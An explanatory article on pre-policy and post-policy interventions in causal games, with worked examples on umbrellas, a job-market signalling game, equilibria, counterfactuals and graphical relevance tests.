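# Pre-policy and post-policy interventions: when agents can respond to a change and when they cannot

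## What is the difference between a pre-policy and a post-policy intervention?

An intervention is a change that someone makes to a system from outside, as when a government raises a tax or an experimenter moves the food in a maze. Many systems contain agents, which are people, animals, firms or programs that choose what to do in view of the consequences. An agent's policy is its whole plan for what to do in each situation it may meet. The effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents can take it into account when they choose their policies. If they can, it is a *pre-policy intervention*. A *post-policy intervention* leaves the policies they have already chosen unchanged, except for any action it directly overrides. The terms come from research on causal games, which combines the mathematics of cause and effect with game theory, but they apply to taxes and traffic rules as well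 as to software.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance of 1, and getting wet is a nuisance of 3. At a 20% chance of rain, the expected nuisance of going without is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the person leaves the umbrella at home. Then the chance of rain rises to 80%. If this change is a post-policy intervention, the person has already decided to leave the umbrella at home and doesn't know about the change, so the expected nuisance rises to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it is a pre-policy intervention, the person knows about the change and can reconsider, so they carry the umbrella and the nuisance is only 1.

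The wetter weather therefore leaves the person worse off by 1.8 if the policy stays as it was and by 0.4 if the person can revise it. The person never carries an umbrella in the first case and carries one every day in the second. Both figures are correct, because 1.8 is the effect of more rain on someone who goes on as before and 0.4 is the effect on someone who has noticed the change. The person who gets soaked is still acting reasonably, since leaving the umbrella at home is the best policy whenever the chance of rain is below one in three, and 20% was the only figure that person had.

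### Causal graphs, observations and interventions

A causal graph joins variables with arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A influences B directly. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each of its values given the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). In an introductory post on the Alignment Forum, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use the example of a garden sprinkler and a lawn. The arrow runs from sprinkler to grass because turning the sprinkler on today would change how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow would not affect the sprinkler today. They add the condition that nobody predicts the intervention, and when that condition fails, the intervention is pre-policy.

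The umbrella example needs a slightly larger graph if the person can look at the sky before leaving. Dark clouds appear on a quarter of mornings, and rain follows on 80% of the dark mornings and none of the clear ones, so it still rains on 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of days. Arrows run from the sky to the rain and to the umbrella, and from the rain and the umbrella to the cost. A person who carries the umbrella only under dark clouds has a cost of 1 on a quarter of days, or 0.25 on average, compared with 0.6 for never carrying it.

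A neighbour who sees this person with an umbrella can infer dark clouds and should expect rain with probability 0.8. Suppose the neighbour instead walks over on a random morning and puts an umbrella in the person's hand. That umbrella is no evidence about the sky, so the probability of rain remains 0.2. In symbols, P(rain | umbrella) = 0.8, while P(rain | do(umbrella)) = 0.2, where do(...) marks an intervention rather than an observation.

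The arithmetic behind this is simple. The probability of a whole day's events is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(sky) × P(rain | sky) × P(umbrella | sky) × P(cost | rain, umbrella)

The neighbour's push replaces the factor P(umbrella | sky) with the certainty of an umbrella and leaves the other factors unchanged. This is a *hard* intervention, meaning that it sets a variable to a single value. A *soft* intervention gives the variable a new probability distribution, such as an 80% chance of rain instead of 20%.

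We are assuming that the other factors stay the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl adopts this as a convention in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), first published in 1994, where each function in the model remains constant unless someone specifically alters it. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) justifies the assumption with an everyday example, that turning a hose on or off does not affect the way rain wets the ground. The assumption is hard to dispute for hoses and rain, but it may well fail when a factor such as P(umbrella | sky) describes somebody's choice. The person chose with the old chance of rain in mind, so changing P(rain | sky) may change P(umbrella | sky) too.

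### How agents enter the graph

A causal game deals with this by leaving the factors for decisions blank for the agents to fill in. It contains chance variables, decision variables and payoff variables, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it acts. A *decision rule* maps whatever the agent may observe at one decision to a probability for each available action. "Carry the umbrella if the sky is dark, otherwise leave it" is a decision rule whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. An agent's policy consists of all its decision rules, and a *policy profile* contains one policy for each agent. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, point out that a decision rule has the same form as the probability distribution of a chance variable. So once every agent has chosen its policy, the game becomes an ordinary network of probabilities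 with no decisions left in it, and the usual calculations apply.

The usual assumption is that each agent plays a *best response*. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) defines this as a policy that gives the agent at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative, with everyone else's policies held fixed. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. Assuming best responses does not always give a single prediction, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. For example, when two people meet in a narrow corridor, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another.

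An agent may need to know another agent's decision rule to choose a best response, even when the other agent doesn't need to know the first agent's rule. In Koller and Milch's example, Alice is considering poisoning a tree that blocks her view of the ocean. The tree belongs to her neighbour Bob, who can see whether it is getting sick and can pay for a tree doctor. Poisoning the tree is worthwhile for Alice only if Bob would not call the doctor, so she needs to know his decision rule. Bob doesn't need to know hers, because he can see the state of the tree, and how it got sick doesn't affect whether a doctor is worth the money.

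Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, add these dependencies to the graph. They call the events, actions and payoffs *object-level variables*. To each of these they attach a *mechanism variable*, whose value is the rule or probability distribution that generates the object-level variable. For a decision, the mechanism variable holds the decision rule; for anything else it holds the parameters, such as the chance of rain. Arrows also run into each decision rule from the other mechanisms the agent would want to know about when choosing it. The result is a *mechanised game*. A *rationality relation* specifies which decision rules an agent may choose given the other mechanisms. It can require a best response, or it can allow the agent to settle for a good enough payoff. A policy profile that satisfies every agent's rationality relation is a *rational outcome*.

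For the umbrella, the two levels look like this.

| Object-level variable | Its mechanism variable | A change to the variable itself | A change to the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it rains today | The chance of rain under each kind of sky | A burst pipe soaks the street this morning | The climate becomes wetter |
| Whether the person carries an umbrella today | The person's decision rule | A neighbour hands over an umbrella | An employer makes umbrellas compulsory |
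| Today's cost | The costs of carrying and of getting wet | A stranger lends a dry coat | Lighter umbrellas come on the market |

The graph has an arrow from the chance of rain to the decision rule, because the best rule depends on that chance, but no arrow from today's rain to the decision rule. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, such as the chance of rain, and its effect can reach the agents' decision rules along the arrows. A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable, such as today's rain, which has no path to those rules. The case of the person who doesn't hear about the wetter climate is also post-policy, because the modeller draws the day's rain from the new distribution, with an 80% chance of rain, without changing the mechanism variable that the decision rule responds to.

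A pre-policy intervention can change payoffs or probabilities as well as decision rules, so despite its name it need not be a change to anyone's policy. In a post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues on what makes something an agent, Mr Jones, the gardener of the sprinkler example, replaces his lawn with a type of grass that needs less water. This changes the mechanism for the grass, and Mr Jones may then water less. The similar term "policy intervention" has a different meaning in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where it replaces a decision rule and keeps all the other equations the same, so no other agent responds to it.

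When an intervention sets a decision rule from outside, the agent who owns that rule cannot respond at that decision, however well informed it is, but other agents can. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues describe birds that like to eat newly sown grass seed but cannot see from afar whether a lawn has any. They can see only whether the sprinkler is on, which is more likely when the grass is new. Suppose the water company fits a timer that runs Mr Jones's sprinkler every morning. Mr Jones can no longer change when he waters, though he might buy a net if the model gives him that option. Birds that have found out about the timer stop treating a running sprinkler as a sign of seed, while the others keep coming to it. Hammond, Fox and colleagues work through the same type of change in a job market, where a lottery decides who goes to university and the employer knows it.

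### Reacting under a rule and revising the rule

An agent's behaviour can still change after a post-policy intervention, because the decision rule stays fixed but its output depends on what the agent observes. Take a person who carries an umbrella only under dark clouds. If dark mornings rise from 25% to 75% of all mornings, the person will carry the umbrella on three days in four, and the average cost will rise from 0.25 to 0.75. An onlooker would report a marked change in habits, but the person is following the same rule as before.

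Things go differently if the change breaks the link on which the rule depends. Leave the skies as they were in the beginning, with a quarter of mornings dark, but let rain now fall on 80% of clear days too. Someone who keeps to the old rule stays dry on dark days, at a cost of 1, and walks unprotected into the rain on most of the others:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.05

Someone who knows of the change carries the umbrella every day and loses 1. Closing the gap requires a new rule, because looking at the sky each morning, which used to be an excellent guide, no longer helps.

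*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) makes the same point with a thermostat, as part of an argument about what should count as an agent. A thermostat reacts to temperature, but if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat does not adapt. It keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder.

If an agent would have done the same thing before the change, given exactly the observations it has now, it is reacting under its old rule. This test is easy to apply to a thermostat. It can be difficult to apply to people, because they also observe news of the change, and a modeller has to decide whether their old rule already included a response to such news. Whether they count as following the old rule depends on which observations the model includes.

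### Information, not the order of events

An intervention is pre-policy if agents are aware of it when they choose their decision rules, and post-policy if they are not. Kenton and colleagues first introduce the terms by timing, as interventions that come before or after agents select their decision rules, but immediately restate the distinction in terms of awareness. Hammond, Fox and colleagues explicitly say that the difference results from the information available to agents when they make their decisions, not from the order of play.

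In both calculations in the opening example, the person leaves the house before the rain comes, so the order of events cannot explain why the answers are 2.4 and 1. They differ because the person knew about the 80% when choosing in one calculation but not in the other. The date of the intervention doesn't determine its type either. If a city announces in January that parking fees will double in July, drivers can plan for it, so the change is pre-policy even though it takes effect after they choose. If the police hid a speed camera behind a hedge last year, it is a post-policy intervention for a driver who has never heard of it, even though it was there before the driver chose a speed. The agent also has to learn of the change in time to act on it. A person who reads the new forecast at the office, with the umbrella at home, gets as wet on the way back as someone who never read it.

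An agent can know about a change simply by having learned from experience with it. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Heading right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 and heading left with probability 0.3, so an experienced mouse heads right. Suppose the experimenter now reverses the odds, so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. If this happens in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still heads right and its chance of finding the cheese falls to 0.3. If it happens in every trial, the mouse learns to head left and its chance is 0.7 again.

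Kenton and colleagues explain the distinction using repeated situations. A pre-policy intervention is a change that holds across all the repetitions, so agents can learn to respond to it, and a post-policy intervention is a change in one repetition after agents have finished learning. This reading is useful because experimenters can carry out both kinds of intervention. It is less helpful for one-off events, where people adapt because somebody has told them about the change.

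The distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions matters more for single agents than Hammond, Fox and colleagues suggest. They write that a soft intervention on an object-level variable and a hard intervention on its mechanism are "essentially equivalent" with one agent but differ with several. This is true if the intervention overrides the agent's only decision, because no agent is left to respond, but it is wrong for the umbrella and mouse examples, where the answer depends on whether the single agent can revise its policy.

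### Where the terms come from

These graphs are older than the terms "pre-policy" and "post-policy". Pearl's 1994 paper adds an extra node for each variable to represent an outside force that may set its value. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid developed a related idea using influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that include decisions. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) explains that his diagrams put the intervention in a box to mark it as a person's decision rather than a random event. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) explains that the variable describes what value occurred, while the extra node describes whether that value came about naturally or by intervention. His 2002 work also drew nodes for the mechanisms themselves. However, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that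 no arrows led into those nodes, so a change in one mechanism could not lead to a change in another.

The missing arrows came from game theory. Koller and Milch presented multi-agent influence diagrams at a symposium in 2001 and published the journal article in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2003. They wanted to solve large games faster by working out which other decision rules an agent needs to know to choose its own, as Alice needs to know Bob's. To test whether one decision's rule was relevant to another decision, they gave the first decision a "dummy" parent that stood for its rule, then checked whether this parent could influence the payoffs that the second decision was meant to secure. They did not study interventions, and they asked only whether other decision rules were relevant, not whether probabilities and payoffs were.

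Hammond, Fox and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They gave every variable a mechanism, drew arrows into the decision rules from probabilities and payoffs as well as from other decision rules, and interpreted the arrows as causal. The names "pre-policy" and "post-policy" appeared slightly earlier, in a 2022 paper by Kenton and colleagues, who credited them to Hammond and colleagues' forthcoming article. In both papers, either all the agents can respond to an intervention or none can. Mishra and colleagues removed that restriction in 2024, so that each agent may know about some interventions and not others.

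## How is the effect of each kind of intervention calculated?

The umbrella example needed only a line or two of arithmetic because one person was choosing and the weather did not respond. With two agents, each one's best policy depends on the other's, so we have to find a pair of policies that are each best given the other before we can calculate the effect of a change. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond and colleagues work through a job-market example of this kind, a variation on the economist Michael Spence's model of education as a signal.

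A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university and then applies to a firm. The firm wants hard workers, but its automated hiring system can see only whether an applicant has a degree. Nothing that the worker learns at university is of any use to the firm, so a degree matters only for what it suggests about the person who has it. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, describes the payoffs in words, and they come to this:

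| Worker's temperament | Firm's choice | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Hires | 5, less 1 for university | 3 |
| Hard-working | Rejects | 0, less 1 for university | −1 |
| Lazy | Hires | 5, less 2 for university | −2 |
| Lazy | Rejects | 0, less 2 for university | 0 |

The worker pays the cost of university only if they attend. The firm misses an opportunity when it rejects a hard worker, so it loses 1.

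### Building the mechanised game

The object-level graph has five variables: the worker's temperament, whether the worker attends university, whether the firm offers a job, and the two payoffs. An arrow runs from temperament to attendance, because workers know their own temperament, and another runs from attendance to the job offer, because the firm sees the degree. There is no arrow from temperament to the job offer. The worker's payoff has arrows from temperament, attendance and the offer, while the firm's payoff has arrows only from temperament and the offer.

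Each of these five variables then gets a mechanism variable as an extra parent. The one for temperament holds the 50% chance of being hard-working, and those for the payoffs hold the figures in the table. The other two hold decision rules. The worker's rule gives the probability of attending when hard-working and the probability of attending when lazy. The firm's rule gives the probability *g* of hiring a graduate and the probability *n* of hiring a non-graduate.

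An agent could in principle choose its decision rule in view of every other mechanism, which makes four possible arrows into each rule, but not all of them are needed. The worker cares how the firm treats graduates and non-graduates. Once the worker knows that, the firm's reasons make no difference, so we can drop the arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule. We can drop the arrow from the worker's payoffs to the firm's rule on the same grounds. The next section gives a graphical test for finding arrows that can be dropped. The remaining arrows include one from the worker's rule to the firm's rule and one back. Object-level graphs never contain a loop like this, but mechanism variables may, and the loop is why the game can have several solutions.

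Finally, we state the rationality relations. Here both agents play best responses, so for each decision

allowed rules = every rule *r* that maximises E[agent's payoff | *r*, other mechanisms]

Hammond and colleagues use a relation rather than a function because several rules can be equally good. For instance, if no worker goes to university, the firm earns the same amount whatever the value of *g*. They require only that the relation allow at least one rule in each situation. They also assume that all agents know the parameters, so the firm knows that half of all workers are hard-working, even though it can't tell which half an applicant belongs to.

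### The equilibria of the job market

Suppose an applicant is hard-working with probability *h*. Hiring earns the firm 3*h* − 2(1 − *h*) = 5*h* − 2 on average, and rejecting earns it −*h*. So the firm should hire if *h* is above one third, and is indifferent if *h* is exactly one third. Half of all workers are hard-working, so a firm that learns nothing from degrees hires everyone and earns 0.5 per applicant.

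The worker compares 5*g* minus the cost of university with 5*n*. A hard worker is better off getting a degree if it raises the chance of a job by more than 0.2, and a lazy worker if it raises the chance by more than 0.4.

One possibility is that nobody attends university. Half of the non-graduates are then hard-working, so the firm hires them all (*n* = 1) and each worker gets 5. A worker who attended would get at most 4, so none wants to. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates does not affect its payoff, and *g* can be anything from 0 to 1.

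In another outcome, everybody attends university. Half of the graduates are then hard-working, and the firm hires every graduate (*g* = 1). A hard-working worker gets 4 and a lazy one gets 3, so the average is 3.5. Lazy workers attend because their prospects without a degree are poor. They would stay away if 5*n* were more than 3, so *n* has to be 0.6 or less. Being this strict doesn't hurt the firm, because it never meets a non-graduate.

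There is also an equilibrium in between, where lazy workers do not attend and hard workers attend with probability 0.5. Out of 100 workers, 25 are then graduates, all of them hard-working, and the firm hires them all. Of the 75 non-graduates, 25 are hard-working. This is exactly one third, so the firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting non-graduates and can hire them with probability *n* = 0.8. A hard worker then gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without one, and so is also indifferent. A lazy worker gets 4 by not attending and only 3 by attending. The worker's expected payoff is therefore 4.

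The game has no other equilibria. If only hard workers went to university, the firm would hire all graduates and reject everyone else. Lazy workers would then switch to attending, since they would get 3 by attending and 0 by staying away.

The firm earns 0.5 per applicant in every equilibrium. In the coin-toss equilibrium, for example, it gains 3 on each of 25 graduates and loses one third on each of 75 non-graduates, for a net gain of 50 per 100 applicants. Degrees in this market therefore impose a cost on workers without increasing the firm's earnings.

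### What counts as an answer, and the two recipes

Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a question about an intervention as a set. For an event *x* and an intervention *I*, the answer is

{ P<sub>π</sub>(*x* after *I*) : π is a rational outcome of the game after *I* }

Here π is a policy profile, and P<sub>π</sub> is the probability distribution it produces. Expected payoffs are calculated the same way, with one value for each rational outcome.

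The intervention appears twice in this definition. It can change which policy profiles are rational, and it can change what happens under a given profile. A post-policy intervention leaves the mechanism variables alone, so the rational outcomes after it are the same as before and only the second effect remains. This gives two recipes:

- For a pre-policy intervention, change the mechanism, find the rational outcomes of the altered game, and calculate the result under each.
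- For a post-policy intervention, find the rational outcomes of the original game, fix the policies, and only then make the change.

The post-policy method takes less computation when there are many changes to examine, because we solve the game once and reuse the solutions, whereas the pre-policy method may require solving a new game for each change.

When a pre-policy intervention targets a decision rule, it replaces the rationality relation for that decision. The new relation may allow only one rule, such as "always attend", or let the agent choose from a shorter list of rules.

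### Compulsory university

Suppose a regulation sends every worker to university and the firm knows about it. The firm now expects half of all graduates to be hard-working, so it hires them. The average cost of university is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, so the worker's average payoff is 5 - 1.5 = 3.5. This is the only possible answer because the firm is the only agent with a choice left and it has a clear best reply.

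Now suppose that someone makes a worker attend without the firm's knowledge. The hiring system sees a degree and applies the rule it already had. The worker is still as likely to be lazy as hard-working, so the expected payoff is

5*g* − 1.5

If everybody was attending anyway, or if hard workers were tossing a coin, then *g* = 1 and the payoff is 3.5 again. If nobody was attending, *g* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the payoff can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues report only the two endpoints, but every value in between is also an answer under their definition.

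The worst case is a market where workers never have degrees and the firm's system would reject anyone who did. The worker pays for a degree and loses a job that was certain without it. The firm also loses, since its payoff from this applicant is *g* − 0.5, which is −0.5 when *g* = 0. It would have hired the worker if it had known why the worker had a degree.

### A lottery for university places

In the other change that Hammond and colleagues consider, a lottery sends each worker to university with probability one half, regardless of temperament. If the firm knows this, it can no longer infer a worker's temperament from a degree. Half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates are hard-working, so it hires everyone. On average, the worker gets 5 minus half the average cost of university, or 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

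They do not work out the secret version of the lottery, but the same method applies. Half the time the worker has a degree and meets the firm's rule for graduates, and the other half the worker meets its rule for non-graduates. The expected payoff is

0.5 × 5*g* + 0.5 × 5*n* − 0.75 = 2.5(*g* + *n*) − 0.75

If nobody was attending, *n* = 1 and *g* is not determined, so the result is between 1.75 and 4.25. In the coin-toss equilibrium, *g* = 1 and *n* = 0.8, so the result is 3.75. If everybody was attending, *g* = 1 and *n* is at most 0.6, so the result is between 1.75 and 3.25. Across all three cases, the result ranges from 1.75 to 4.25.

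The worker's expected payoffs, with "secret" meaning that the firm does not know of the change, are as follows:

| Equilibrium before the change | No change | Compulsory, secret | Compulsory, known | Lottery, secret | Lottery, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Hard workers toss a coin | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everybody attends | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

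The lottery leaves the worker worse off in every equilibrium if the firm doesn't know about it. If the firm does know, the worker is better off than before, unless nobody was attending in the first place.

The first of these results follows from a general rule. If agents play best responses, a post-policy intervention that overrides an agent's decision can never raise that agent's own expected payoff. The worker could already have tossed a coin over university, and the firm would have treated the worker the same way, so if tossing a coin had been better, the worker would already have been doing it. This argument does not apply to a known lottery, because a known lottery changes how the firm treats applicants. In the coin-toss equilibrium, the firm turns away one non-graduate in five because hard workers are scarce among non-graduates. Once a known lottery decides who attends, the lack of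 a degree is no longer a bad sign, and the firm stops turning anyone away.

A regulation can also narrow an agent's choice without dictating it. Suppose the firm must treat graduates and non-graduates alike, so that *g* = *n*. Hiring everyone earns it 0.5 per applicant and rejecting everyone loses it 0.5, so it hires everyone. Workers who know this skip university and get 5. Workers who don't know keep attending as before, although a degree no longer helps them. On average they get 4.75 if hard workers were tossing a coin to decide (a quarter of all workers attend and lose 1 each) and 3.5 if everybody was attending. Hammond and colleagues model a British regulator's proposal for insurance prices with the same kind of restriction.

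The two methods can also be combined. Suppose the firm knows about the lottery, and then somebody secretly sends one worker to university outside the lottery. We first solve the game with the lottery, which gives *g* = *n* = 1, and then impose the attendance, which gives 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Without the lottery, the answer for the same secret change could be as low as −1.5. The lottery removes this uncertainty because the firm meets graduates regularly and has a definite best reply to them.

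### Seeing a graduate is different from making one

The figures above are for interventions. If we instead only observe that a worker went to university, the observation tells us about both the worker and the equilibrium. It rules out the equilibrium in which nobody attends. If everybody attends, the expected payoff is 3.5. If hard workers toss a coin to decide whether to attend, a graduate must be hard-working and gets 4. The worker's expected payoff is therefore 3.5 or 4, compared with −1.5 to 3.5 for secretly making the worker attend.

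We could also observe a decision rule, which can only select among the equilibria that the game already has. If we learn that the worker attends whatever their temperament, only the equilibrium where everybody attends is left, and the answer is 3.5. If we learn that the worker attends on the toss of a coin, whether hard-working or lazy, no equilibrium fits and the set of answers is empty. If we instead impose the coin-toss rule and the firm knows about it, the answer is 4.25, because intervening on a decision rule makes a new game.

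Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give a similar example from military deterrence. A country has strong or weak forces with equal probability and sends its adversary an explicit or a vague warning. In the equilibrium they examine, one of eight, the country warns explicitly only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the country is weak, whatever the warning. The country's payoff is 1 if there is no attack and −1 if it is attacked while weak. An observer who sees an explicit warning can infer that the country is strong and expects a payoff of 1. If allies instead force the country to always warn explicitly, it is still weak half the time, so the expected payoff is 0. Vonk and colleagues classify this as a post-policy intervention. The adversary ignores the warning in this equilibrium, so learning about the allies' pressure would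 give it no reason to change its rule.

### What to do with several equilibria

A range from −1.5 to 3.5 isn't much help to someone deciding whether to send a worker to university. Hammond and colleagues suggest several ways to get a usable answer from a set.

We can ask whether a statement holds in every equilibrium or in at least one. For example, secret compulsion doesn't make the worker better off in any equilibrium, but it makes the worker worse off only in some, because it changes nothing if everybody attends anyway. We can also report only the bounds, −1.5 and 3.5.

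A third option is to assign a probability to each equilibrium and take the average. Fox does something similar in a procedure for general questions about interventions, which draws one rational outcome uniformly at random. But "uniformly" is ambiguous here. Suppose each of the three kinds of equilibrium gets a weight of one third, and *g* is equally likely to take any value when nobody attends. Secret compulsion then gives an average of 1 when nobody attends and 3.5 in the other two kinds, or about 2.67 overall. We could instead spread the probability evenly over the individual equilibria. Those where nobody attends form a line of length 1, since *g* runs from 0 to 1. Those where everybody attends form a line of length 0.6, and the coin-toss equilibrium is a single point with no length. The weights become 5/8, 3/8 and 0, and the average falls to about 1.94. Neither weighting is more neutral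 than the other, so choosing one requires some evidence about which equilibrium is likely.

Some of that evidence is easy to get. The share of workers with degrees is 0%, 25% or 100% in the three cases, so an analyst can tell which kind of equilibrium the market is in by counting graduates. But if the share is 0%, no graduate has ever applied, so the analyst can't learn *g* from any amount of data on the undisturbed market. The analyst would have to look inside the hiring system or send it an applicant with a degree.

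Stricter assumptions about rationality can also remove equilibria, but they don't help here. One well-known refinement, *trembling-hand perfection*, requires policies to remain best responses when agents occasionally make mistakes. Suppose nobody means to attend university but a few workers do so by accident. If lazy workers make this mistake more than twice as often as hard workers, fewer than a third of graduates are hard-working, so the firm should reject graduates. If both types make it equally often, the firm should hire graduates. The refinement accepts an equilibrium if some pattern of increasingly rare mistakes supports it, so it rules out no value of *g*.

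*Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) includes a rule for selecting an equilibrium in its definition of a game. Its framework has four families of interventions that, like a pre-policy intervention, require solving the system again after the change. If the rule always picks one equilibrium, the calculation gives a single answer, though that answer is only as well justified as the rule.

A game may also have no Nash equilibrium, which leaves the set of answers empty. Hammond and colleagues show that this can happen if agents forget what they did or knew earlier and randomize independently at each decision. It can't happen in the job market game, where each agent acts only once.

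Pre-policy interventions raise an extra difficulty when the new game has several equilibria. Compulsory attendance and the lottery each had a single answer when the firm knew of them only because they left the worker no choice. Suppose instead that a subsidy halves the cost of university and everybody knows it. There are again three kinds of equilibrium. The worker gets 5 if nobody attends, 4.5 if hard workers toss a coin (the firm now hires non-graduates with probability 0.9) and 4.25 if everybody attends. If hard workers were tossing coins before the subsidy, the worker's payoff was 4, and it may rise by 1, 0.5 or 0.25. If nobody was attending, it may stay at 5 or fall. The definition gives the equilibria of the new game but doesn't connect them to those of the old one. A market where nobody attends seems likely to stay that way after a modest subsidy, but that is an additional assumption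 about how people settle on an equilibrium.

### Counterfactuals

The connection between old and new equilibria matters even more for a *counterfactual*, a question about what would have happened in a case we have already observed. For example, how well would a worker who didn't go to university have done if they had gone? Vonk and colleagues leave such questions out of their guide because the practical usefulness of counterfactuals is in dispute. Hammond and colleagues include them and adapt Pearl's three-step method. The steps are *abduction*, which uses the observation to update our beliefs about the hidden facts of the case; *action*, which makes the hypothetical change; and *prediction*, which calculates the result.

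Take the coin-toss equilibrium. For abduction, we note that the worker stayed away, and that one third of the workers who stay away are hard-working. For action, we set attendance to "yes" and leave temperament alone. For prediction, we apply the firm's rule, which is to hire every graduate. The worker gets 5 and pays 1 with probability one third or 2 with probability two thirds:

5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 10/3, or about 3.33

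In this equilibrium, the worker's expected payoff is 4 if we see them attend, 3.5 if we secretly make a random worker attend, and 3.33 if we ask how a worker who stayed away would have done had they attended. The firm follows the same rule in all three cases, so the payoffs differ only because the probability that the worker is hard-working is 1, one half and one third respectively.

The attendance in this question is a post-policy change, so when we imagine the worker attending, the firm's rule and the market's equilibrium remain what they were when the worker stayed away. We therefore repeat the calculation for each equilibrium that fits the observation, which excludes the one where everybody attends. In the equilibrium where nobody attends, which does fit, the observation gives no information about temperament, so the answer is again 5*g* − 1.5. Overall, the answer ranges from −1.5 to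 3.5.

Hammond and colleagues mistakenly give 3.5 as the only answer to this question, and Fox repeats the figure. By their own definition, it is correct only if nobody was attending and the firm was certain to hire a graduate.

Counterfactuals also require more detail about how agents randomise. Suppose a hiring system accepts 60% of non-graduates and 80% of graduates, and it has just rejected a non-graduate. Would it have accepted the same person with a degree? If it draws a separate random number for each kind of applicant, the chance is 80%. If it instead draws a single number between 0 and 1, accepting non-graduates below 0.6 and graduates below 0.8, the rejection means the number was above 0.6, so the chance that it was below 0.8 is one half. Both systems have the same decision rule, so neither the rule nor the assumption of best responses determines which answer is right. Hammond and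 colleagues assume separate draws unless the modeller knows otherwise. That is a reasonable default, but it is better to inspect the program when possible.

### Which decision rules to recompute

If the hypothetical change is pre-policy, at least some agents could have responded to it, so we have to decide how much of our knowledge of their actual rules still applies. The simplest approach is to recompute every rule and ignore which equilibrium the agents were actually in. Hammond and colleagues use this approach for their main definition, partly because it matches earlier work on causal models with loops. For instance, they ask how a worker whose rule is never to attend would have done with the rule of always attending, if the firm had known. The firm would have hired graduates, so the answer is 3.5.

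Recomputing every rule can discard relevant knowledge. In the earlier example of two people meeting in a corridor, keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria. Suppose we have seen that they keep right, and we ask whether they would still have done so if the café at the far end had announced shorter opening hours. They would, because the café's hours don't affect which side they walk on. But if we recompute every rule, both equilibria become possible again, and we can conclude only that they might have kept right.

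The alternative is to keep as many of the actual rules as possible, which Hammond and colleagues call the "closest possible world" principle. Keeping every rule that has no path from the change and recomputing the rest settles the corridor case. But Fox points out that this recomputes too much, because a change can have a path to a rule without making any difference to it. In the umbrella example, an arrow runs from the chance of rain to the person's decision rule, but if the chance rises from 20% to 25%, the best rule is still to leave the umbrella at home because the chance is below one in three.

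Fox's algorithm therefore checks whether a change makes a difference. It groups together rules that depend on one another, as the worker's and the firm's rules do, and goes through the groups in order, starting with those that influence the others. It keeps a group if the set of rational responses is the same in the actual and the hypothetical case, and otherwise recomputes it. This takes more work than recomputing everything, and in the job market both approaches give the same answers to the two counterfactual questions that Hammond and colleagues ask.

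Econometricians face a similar choice when their models narrow the outcome down to a set of possibilities without picking one. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) leaves the analyst to specify how the outcome under the change relates to the observed data and the hidden factors behind them. For conventions such as which side to walk on, it makes sense to keep the actual rules wherever the change gives nobody a reason to depart from them. Recomputing everything is more appropriate if the change is large enough to unsettle the convention, as when a country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right.

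## When do the two calculations give the same answer?

The pre-policy and post-policy answers can differ only if the change would lead some agent to choose differently. We can often rule this out from the graph, without solving the game. To do so, we need to know which mechanisms are *relevant* to which decision rules. A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing it, while holding all the others fixed, can change the set of rational choices for the rule.

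Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, a mechanism is relevant if switching between even one pair of its values affects the agent's choice. So a relevant mechanism may change in many ways without affecting that choice. An irrelevant mechanism never affects the choice directly, but it may affect it through another agent.

### How to find relevance in a graph

The graphical test for relevance uses *d-separation*, a way to work out from a causal graph whether learning about one variable could give us information about another. We look at every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether any variable on the path blocks it.

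In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing the value of the middle variable blocks the path. In the job market, for example, temperament affects whether an applicant gets a degree, which affects whether the firm hires them. Once we know whether the applicant has a degree, and we know the firm's rule, knowing their temperament as well doesn't help us predict whether the firm will hire them.

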